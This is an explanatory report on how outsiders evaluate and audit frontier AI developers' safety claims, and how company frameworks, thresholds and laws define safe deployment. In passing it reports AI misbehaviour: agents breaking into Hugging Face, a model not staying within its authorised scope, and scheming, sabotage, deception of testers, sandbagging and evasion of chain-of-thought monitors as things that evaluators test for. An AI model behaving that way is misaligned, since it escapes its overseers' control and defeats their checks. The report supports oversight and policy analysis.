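# Third-party evaluation and common benchmarks for comparing frontier AI developers' safety claims

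## What developers claim about safety and who checks it

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their models write software, answer biology questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies tell customers, governments and the public that these models are safe enough to train, use and release. Such statements are safety claims, meaning assertions by a developer that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a named risk below some level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse of a model, such as for a cyberattack or a weapon; model behavior that nobody intended; theft or sabotage involving the model or private data; and harms that grow out of people's interactions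 with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Outsiders struggle to check safety claims because the developer runs most of the tests, keeps the records and earns money from the release. Developers also have some good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as the computing power behind a model, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to let a few outsiders see more than the public does and report their conclusions.

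### Four kinds of claim

It helps to sort safety claims by what would prove them false.

A developer may claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and one competent tester can disprove this by getting the model to demonstrate that ability. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, contains a representative example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". In practice, developers argue such claims at greater length. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a whole chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing in October, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

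Often the developer concedes that the model has the ability but claims that its safeguards hold. The model refuses certain requests, a filter blocks them, software monitors what the model does, or the developer gives access only to approved customers. In November 2026 OpenAI gave an outside group, Apollo Research, four claims to test, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim about a safeguard is that if a model reasoned its way towards subverting its developers, the reasoning would be detectable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, their chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read those steps. The claim is false if a model can plan something its developers would forbid without leaving anything the monitor could detect.

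The other three claims in the Apollo pilot are about what the models are trying to do. OpenAI claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, and that models have not attempted it during work inside the company. Together these nearly amount to a claim that the models do not pursue aims their developer did not intend, but OpenAI does not state this outright in any of the three. A model that had such an aim would still satisfy the second and third claims if it recognised when it was being tested and had not yet had an opportunity to act.

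A developer may also claim that it follows its own policy or keeps its public promises. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors, it said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026 (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention an earlier and larger promise. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give evaluators the same access as an employee, and Mowshowitz thinks the November programme falls well short of that. Testing a model could not settle this dispute, because the answer depends on documents, what staff actually did, and which promise the company is held to.

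### Where the claims appear

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The level that triggers the response is called a capability threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer's staff usually first test whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or for release. A developer that reports a model below the threshold is therefore arguing that the model's abilities are too limited to require that response, while one that releases a model above it is arguing that its safeguards are sufficient. Comparing two companies requires knowing which argument each one is making.

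Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports their tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a company's financial statements, which management writes and someone else should check. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that details of how a developer reached its results can be scant, and Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them.

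A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of the danger from its models and practices, and it need not be tied to a model release. This matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders have begun to write such reports too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR received access to several companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a combined report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

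The safety case is the most demanding of these documents. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer needs the specific claim, the test results behind it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the conditions under which the claim holds. Readers of a system card often have only the test results and must guess the rest. OpenAI presents its November assessments as a complement to its own safety cases, which concern training and internal use.

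### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

*Evaluation* is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. NPR reports that researchers typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or to find problematic behaviour. Red-teaming is the adversarial version. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP article, defines it as deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave to expose flaws.

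A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that testers apply in the same way to several models. For its well-known time horizon measure, METR works out how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to a model, and reports the length of task that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* includes this measure among the outside tests of GPT-5, the company's 2025 model. The results can be compared across models, but they don't show that any model is safe.

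An auditor checks whether the evidence, including evidence the public cannot see, shows that a claim is true or a standard is met. Brundage and colleagues define auditing as both verifying what a developer says and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification alone would reveal little about a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release, because such a claim would pass easily.

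Brundage and colleagues wrote that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in January 2026. They nevertheless counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These levels express how much an auditor verified and how much the auditor took on trust. METR has also been cautious about using the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's website, which describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". A developer that mentions such work in a system card is reporting an outside evaluation, which does not mean it has passed an audit.

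### Who checks, and what they can see

The terms for who checks a safety claim come from product certification. In first-party checking, the developer tests its own model. In second-party checking, the tester is someone with a commercial stake in the result, such as a customer who tests before buying or a contractor the developer pays to add to its own team. In third-party checking, the tester neither built the system nor depends on it commercially.

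Actual arrangements don't always fit these categories. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, but as competitors they have a stake in the results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four groups OpenAI admitted in November 2026, but OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessment broadly enough to include all of these arrangements. In its description, an outside assessor may re-examine the developer's tests, study the same question with different methods, or supply expertise and staff when the developer is short of them. Supplying expertise and staff does little to check a developer's claims.

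Most outside testers work through the public product, where they can send inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access. A few testers get more access than ordinary customers, for example to a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates.

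Internal evidence includes training data, test logs, incident reports, minutes and the recollections of staff. METR says the non-public evidence for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report consisted of existing unredacted documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

Access to the model's internals means access to its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, and its activations, the values it computes as it runs. Brundage and colleagues call this white-box access and found that outsiders very rarely have it. Partial access, such as seeing the raw chain of thought, is called grey-box access.

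More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An assessor with a model's full weights but no company records cannot tell whether the company followed its own policy. An assessor with only the public product can try to get past the model's refusals but cannot see what behavior training rewarded, which is why OpenAI's list of materials for Apollo includes training data and records of training interventions.

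Seven evaluators come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, measures how well models work on their own and assesses risks at whole companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, and it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Apollo Research tests models for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not give the model). Its *Scheming research* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for all three. Transluce, a research non-profit, is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as people intend. SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology.

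Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement under which Faculty will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards, among other work. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so whether it counts as a third party is debatable. The remaining two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers fixed before launch.

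### From voluntary pledges to the autumn of 2026

Outside testing began at the developers' invitation. OpenAI dates its own use of it to GPT-4, in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of that model and said it would need to test the final version, and do its own further training on it, to reach a reliable judgement. In July 2023 seven American companies pledged at the White House to put their models through internal and external testing before release, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These promises were voluntary and got little attention outside the field. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Admissions of similar incidents followed, including one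 involving an Australian government website. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's promise to alarm over the Hugging Face attack. By mid-October six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have. California sued OpenAI the same month, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

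## Why developers share no definition of safe deployment

When a developer calls a model safe to deploy, it usually means that the model satisfies the company's own safety framework. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Naver. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in finding common ground. The frameworks do typically set capability thresholds and explain how the company will protect the model from theft. But companies put the thresholds in different places and use different methods to decide whether a model has reached one. They also keep moving the thresholds. By November 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had all replaced the versions on METR's list, and OpenAI was rewriting its own.

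### Chemical and biological weapons in five frameworks

A shared definition should be easiest to find for chemical and biological weapons, which all five companies treat as a serious risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology, but the companies' own texts only partly support this.

The most detailed documents are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, shows how it applied the previous version to a model. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary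 of the policy, describes who approves a release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's June framework (2026) replaced the 2025 documents that supply the dated wording in the table. For xAI, that wording comes from its August (xAI, 2025) and December (xAI, 2025) frameworks.

| Developer | Threshold | Added danger compared with | Evidence | What crossing triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
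| OpenAI | Tier 2: meaningful help for novices creating known threats. Tier 3: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a biological threat without human intervention | For Tier 2, tools available in 2021 | Automated tests with preset scores, expert red-teaming, outside evaluations, then a holistic judgement | Safeguards before release; at the top level, during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
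| Anthropic | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. New weapons: the model can stand in for scarce specialists | Known weapons: unstated. New weapons: for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Evaluations and argument in a risk report, with no fixed list of deciding tests | Known weapons: filters, access controls and security. New weapons: the same protections for more uses, plus advice to policymakers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
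| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers that leads to additional expected harm "at a severe scale" (2025) | The harm expected without the model's help | Threat scenarios, case studies, expert surveys, internal judgement | A safety case before general release | A corporate governance body, according to ConductAtlas |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe (earlier version) | Other means open to the attacker | Threat modelling that separates high-skill from low-skill attackers | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk | Senior managers |
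| xAI | Concern that a model could lower the barrier for people seeking such weapons (2025) | What those people could do without it | Quantitative metrics, plus monitoring of public use on the X platform | Measures to prevent use for weapons of mass destruction | The company itself |

OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons look alike, and they are the best evidence for the consensus the Forum reported. Both concern people with only basic technical training. But OpenAI asks whether those people could create a known threat, while Anthropic also asks whether they could deploy it and whether the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a student make a small quantity of a known toxin might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

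OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify how many novices have to succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the equivalent threshold in OpenAI's main framework could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two testers could therefore get the same result from the same experiment and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The thresholds for new weapons are further apart. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The resulting weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI asks only whether a model could help an expert develop something comparable to an agent in the most dangerous class on the US public health agency's list. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also includes a model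 that can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat by itself, using laboratory equipment.

These differences matter largely because the companies concede that a test score can't settle whether a model is safe to deploy. Someone at each company has to make a judgement. OpenAI's automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will be decisive. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

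### Five choices inside "safe to deploy"

Two developers can both say their models are safe to deploy and mean different things. They may differ on which harms they count, how much risk they tolerate, what they compare the model with, whether they judge it with its safeguards on or off, and whether "deploy" includes use by their own staff.

Companies choose which harms to track in different ways. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will track a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The "measurable" condition is odd, since a risk that nobody can measure yet may still be large. OpenAI left persuasion out of that framework but included it in a May 2026 document as "harmful manipulation", a category in the European rules, and described its approach to it as exploratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator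 Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google DeepMind attributed its list to "early research" without describing a formal method. Meta worked back from catastrophic outcomes to their causes, and added a section on loss of control only in April 2026.

Developers are even vaguer about how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Anthropic looks for a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and then explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attaches a probability to its standard. A company that expects great benefits from its model could accept more risk than a rival with the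 same test results, without either company breaking its policy.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result of a safety comparison. A model only as helpful as the best chatbot of 2023 adds danger compared with the tools of 2021, but none compared with those of 2023. A fixed baseline from either year is better than one that moves, because a developer that compares each new model with its rivals' current models will keep finding that its own release adds little, even while the whole industry's models grow more dangerous. Anthropic calls the comparison with other AI systems marginal risk analysis. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

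Thresholds generally describe what a model could do with its safeguards off. This makes sense because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, and a user could bypass them with a jailbreak (a way of prompting past safeguards). OpenAI adds that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and prompts may draw out more. But developers decide whether to release the model with its safeguards on, so a developer can call a model dangerous and its release safe without contradiction.

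Developers and lawmakers also use the word "deploy" differently. Under California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so use by its own staff does not count. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the word more broadly and describes separate safety reviews for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and now thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access. But OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if it does large-scale research without human involvement, or if its risks from misalignment or automated research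 significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

Internal use also matters in defining safe deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so even a perfect rule for public release would not have prevented the break-in.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's main framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. For cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In 2025, AI Lab Watch said this threshold sounded "extremely high".

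OpenAI had a model at the Critical level within about a year and a half. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical level, and the release began two days later.

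Under OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means that the company needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release; it does not rule out release. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to its full abilities. OpenAI was therefore claiming that refusals and restricted access were enough to contain an ability that it accepted Astra might have.

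In November OpenAI made a different claim about another model with the same rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Only vetted customers can use it. Astra's safety for the public depends largely on the model refusing requests, but GPT-6 Cyber is supposed to comply, so its safety depends much more on OpenAI choosing its customers well and noticing misuse. An assessor would therefore need to check quite different things for the two models, even though they share a rating.

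The rating also does not carry over to other companies. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, so an Anthropic model with Astra's hacking skills would cross no cyber threshold. Anthropic has other rules on misuse, so the missing threshold does not mean it would release such a model carelessly. But nobody can compare the two companies by counting how many thresholds their models have crossed.

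OpenAI doesn't decide every release by thresholds either. The company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a problem with its behaviour rather than its capabilities.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and rules that depend on rivals

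In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which no longer contains that unconditional promise (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had stopped. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic admits in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen".

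Anthropic now publishes its own plans alongside recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to be safe, and it commits to less than it recommends. For models that could help create new biological weapons, it recommends protecting against theft at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

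Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but those promises depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a rival only adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The policy doesn't require a pause when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, which may be the most likely situation.

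Anthropic still slows down at times. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. On 30 November its chief executive said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But when a company only reserves the right to pause, outsiders have no promise to check its conduct against and can only ask why it did or didn't pause.

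*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might change its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. The company said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Meta's earlier "uniquely enable" test could have had a similar effect without mentioning competitors, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model already enables.

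These clauses are weak in practice because they depend on facts a developer usually can't see. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic likewise expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. A developer could relax its rules because it wrongly believes that a rival has done so, and the rival could then point to that decision to justify relaxing its own. Anthropic has a partial check against this. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report. This makes the decision harder to take lightly, but it doesn't give the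 company better information about its rivals.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

Legislators have supplied some common definitions, mostly of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading its developer's control. Cyberattacks count if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which criminals closely directed the model might fall outside the definition.

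New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's definition close to California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

European law defines risk more broadly than California's and sets no minimum number of deaths. Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. An election influence campaign that killed nobody could therefore count as a systemic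 risk in Europe without counting as a catastrophic risk in California.

The Code leaves each signatory to decide how much of any of these risks is acceptable. The company defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, justifies how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin. OpenAI's tiers are one example. If the risk fails the company's test, the company must not simply proceed. But because each company sets its own test, two signatories could tolerate quite different levels of danger and both comply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, combines sample language with placeholder sections that a developer would have to complete.

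Not all companies adopt the legal definitions in their own policies. In December 2025, xAI said the risks in its framework included catastrophic risk as California defines it. OpenAI uses the 50-death and $1 billion figures in its governance framework, although its summary mentions fatalities but not serious injuries. It also says its main framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses the term in what it calls its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory definitions in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people would pass California's threshold but probably fall well short of Anthropic's.

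### One definition or many

There is a serious argument for leaving developers without a shared definition. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, made a version of it in a December 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that sketched possible thresholds for dangerous abilities. He argued that nobody knew enough to set final rules, and that companies would learn more by writing rough ones and revising them than by waiting for the science to mature.

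Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some of the changes corrected mistakes. The company treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then later decided that the level it had chosen didn't warrant them. It dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin because no available test could measure one with confidence. It rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, partly because readers could interpret "doubling the rate of progress" in two ways. If a legislature had copied the 2023 text into law, every developer might now be following rules that Anthropic had abandoned.

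But companies also revise their policies for reasons unrelated to learning. Anthropic dropped its pledge because it feared that its competitors would not pause, not because an experiment had shown that pausing was unnecessary. Variety also teaches little if nobody can compare the results. When one company measures added danger from 2021 and another from 2023, their findings don't show which threshold works better. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges that company's latest revision an improvement overall, but notes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Without that accountability, it is hard to tell whether a company changed its policy to correct a mistake or to give in to competitive pressure.

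By the end of 2026, leading developers were asking for common rules. Anthropic's chief executive proposed mandatory safety thresholds, with government authority to block unsafe models. OpenAI called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It suggested basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity might be a fair indicator of general ability, but on its own it would not show whether a model can help make a weapon, whether its safeguards work or whether it obeys instructions.

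Karnofsky's argument is strongest on where to set thresholds and which tests to use, because researchers are still learning about both. It is much weaker on the baseline year, whether results describe a model with its safeguards off, and whether "deployment" includes internal use. Those are conventions that companies could agree on now, without knowing more about biology or hacking. Better evaluations would help estimate the risk to the public, but they can't determine how much risk the public should bear. At present, the companies that profit from a release mostly decide that for themselves.

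## The case for requiring external audits

Developers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models, because they can release and earn money from a model they find safe, but face delay, repairs or the loss of a lead over rivals if they find otherwise. The case for compulsory audits starts from this conflict, and Brundage and colleagues make that case most fully. They describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet its launch date. They add that even without financial pressure, people in a close-knit team tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, so a company that sincerely wants the truth can still benefit from an outsider who doesn't share its assumptions.

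Miles Brundage, the lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI before he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes auditing and does not intend to become an audit firm. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes his complaint that companies "kind of write their own rules". A commentary in Fortune (2026), published after the summer's agent incidents, points out that drug companies don't decide whether their own trial results justify approval, and that Boeing wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural fault could fly. Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work, which complicates the Boeing comparison but supports the commentary's point.

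The case for requiring external audits doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Brundage notes in *The Launch of AVERI* that electricity and the internet both gave rise to industries of safety testers and security firms, and that nobody had to be a doomsayer to want them. A business worried that a model will delete its files and a health ministry worried about a pandemic can both want an audit, but they would want it to cover different things, which affects who will pay for it.

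### Evidence the public can't see

One way to address developers' conflict of interest is to make them publish more, as several American states now do. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article from the non-profit Fathom, objects that such laws still leave developers "grading their own homework". Full publication would also be a mistake, because the evidence needed to check a safety claim could often help people misuse the model. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop people from getting help with a pathogen. To check this, a sceptic would need to know which attacks the testers tried, which ones got through and what answers the model then gave. The developer is right to withhold such details from the public, so somebody has to examine them on the public's behalf.

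Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to grow, for four reasons. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, so tests of public products will miss them. As criminals and hostile states misuse AI more, developers will have better reasons to keep details of their defences private. Systems that combine several models will be harder to understand from their final output alone. And more capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly.

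In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments that gives independent evaluators a fairly specific job. The framework states that "self-assessment is not enough". Anthropic wants readers of a public risk report to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they knew everything the developer knows. Only someone who has read both the public and unredacted reports can judge whether the public one achieves this. An independent evaluator would therefore receive the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, question the developer, and publish a review. In it, the evaluator would say whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with any of the main claims.

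External audits require the public to trust the auditor, because people who can't see the developer's evidence can't easily tell whether the auditor read it properly. Most supporters of audits therefore also want someone to supervise the auditors.

### Why volunteers are not enough

Outside assessment already happens voluntarily, so the case for requiring it rests on the control that voluntary arrangements leave to developers. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, a few developers accounted for most of the voluntary work. These developers used confidential contracts written for each occasion, and could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what anyone published. Companies also often updated their systems without giving assessors access to reassess them. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can decline an assessment,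 agree to tests of biology but not of sabotage, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome result. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was also voluntary, and the company later withdrew it unilaterally.

The other half of the argument is about competition. A demanding audit takes up staff time, causes delay and may lead to repairs, and the auditor's fee is probably the smallest part of the expense. A rival that skips the audit can still claim its model is safe, and customers can't tell the difference. Economists call this adverse selection. Careful companies bear higher costs for a quality that buyers can't observe, so careless companies have an advantage. A requirement that covered everyone would remove that advantage. It could also show developers whether their rivals follow comparable standards, which they say they don't know. An auditor who worked with several companies could compare them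 and, within the limits of confidentiality, pass on what worked.

This argument is in some tension with another claim Brundage and colleagues make, that developers who pass rigorous audits will win business. If so, careful companies would gain by volunteering and might not need a law. The paper's eight recommended next steps include better incentives through insurance and government purchasing, but not a general legal duty to undergo an audit.

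Customers have more reason to pay for evidence of safety when they would bear the harm themselves. A bank will pay for evidence that a model won't corrupt its records, but it has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model won't help a stranger make a weapon, since nearly all of that damage would fall on other people. For catastrophic risks, the case for requiring audits is therefore considerably stronger than the case for relying on customers to demand them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes a similar distinction, calling for mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system, with rewards for taking part, for harms to people and property.

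An audit requirement would still have to cover the companies that matter. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A smaller laboratory with a dangerous model would be exempt, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Brundage and colleagues mostly set aside open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer of closed models could therefore still complain that some of its competitors did not face the same requirement.

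Supporters also want to require audits before a disaster happens, rather than in response to one. According to Brundage and colleagues, the United States made drug approval compulsory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage has tried to show the pattern more generally by asking several AI systems to score how much scrutiny different technologies received over time. The scores either jumped after a deadly incident or rose slowly over decades. He warns readers not to take the details too seriously, and the drug history is better evidence.

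### Private auditors under a public overseer

Supporters disagree more about who should do the auditing. Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to carry out most audits while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligent work. They give two main reasons for not relying mainly on government auditors. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. Governments will also regulate AI and use it for national security, so making them the main auditors as well would concentrate a lot of power in one place.

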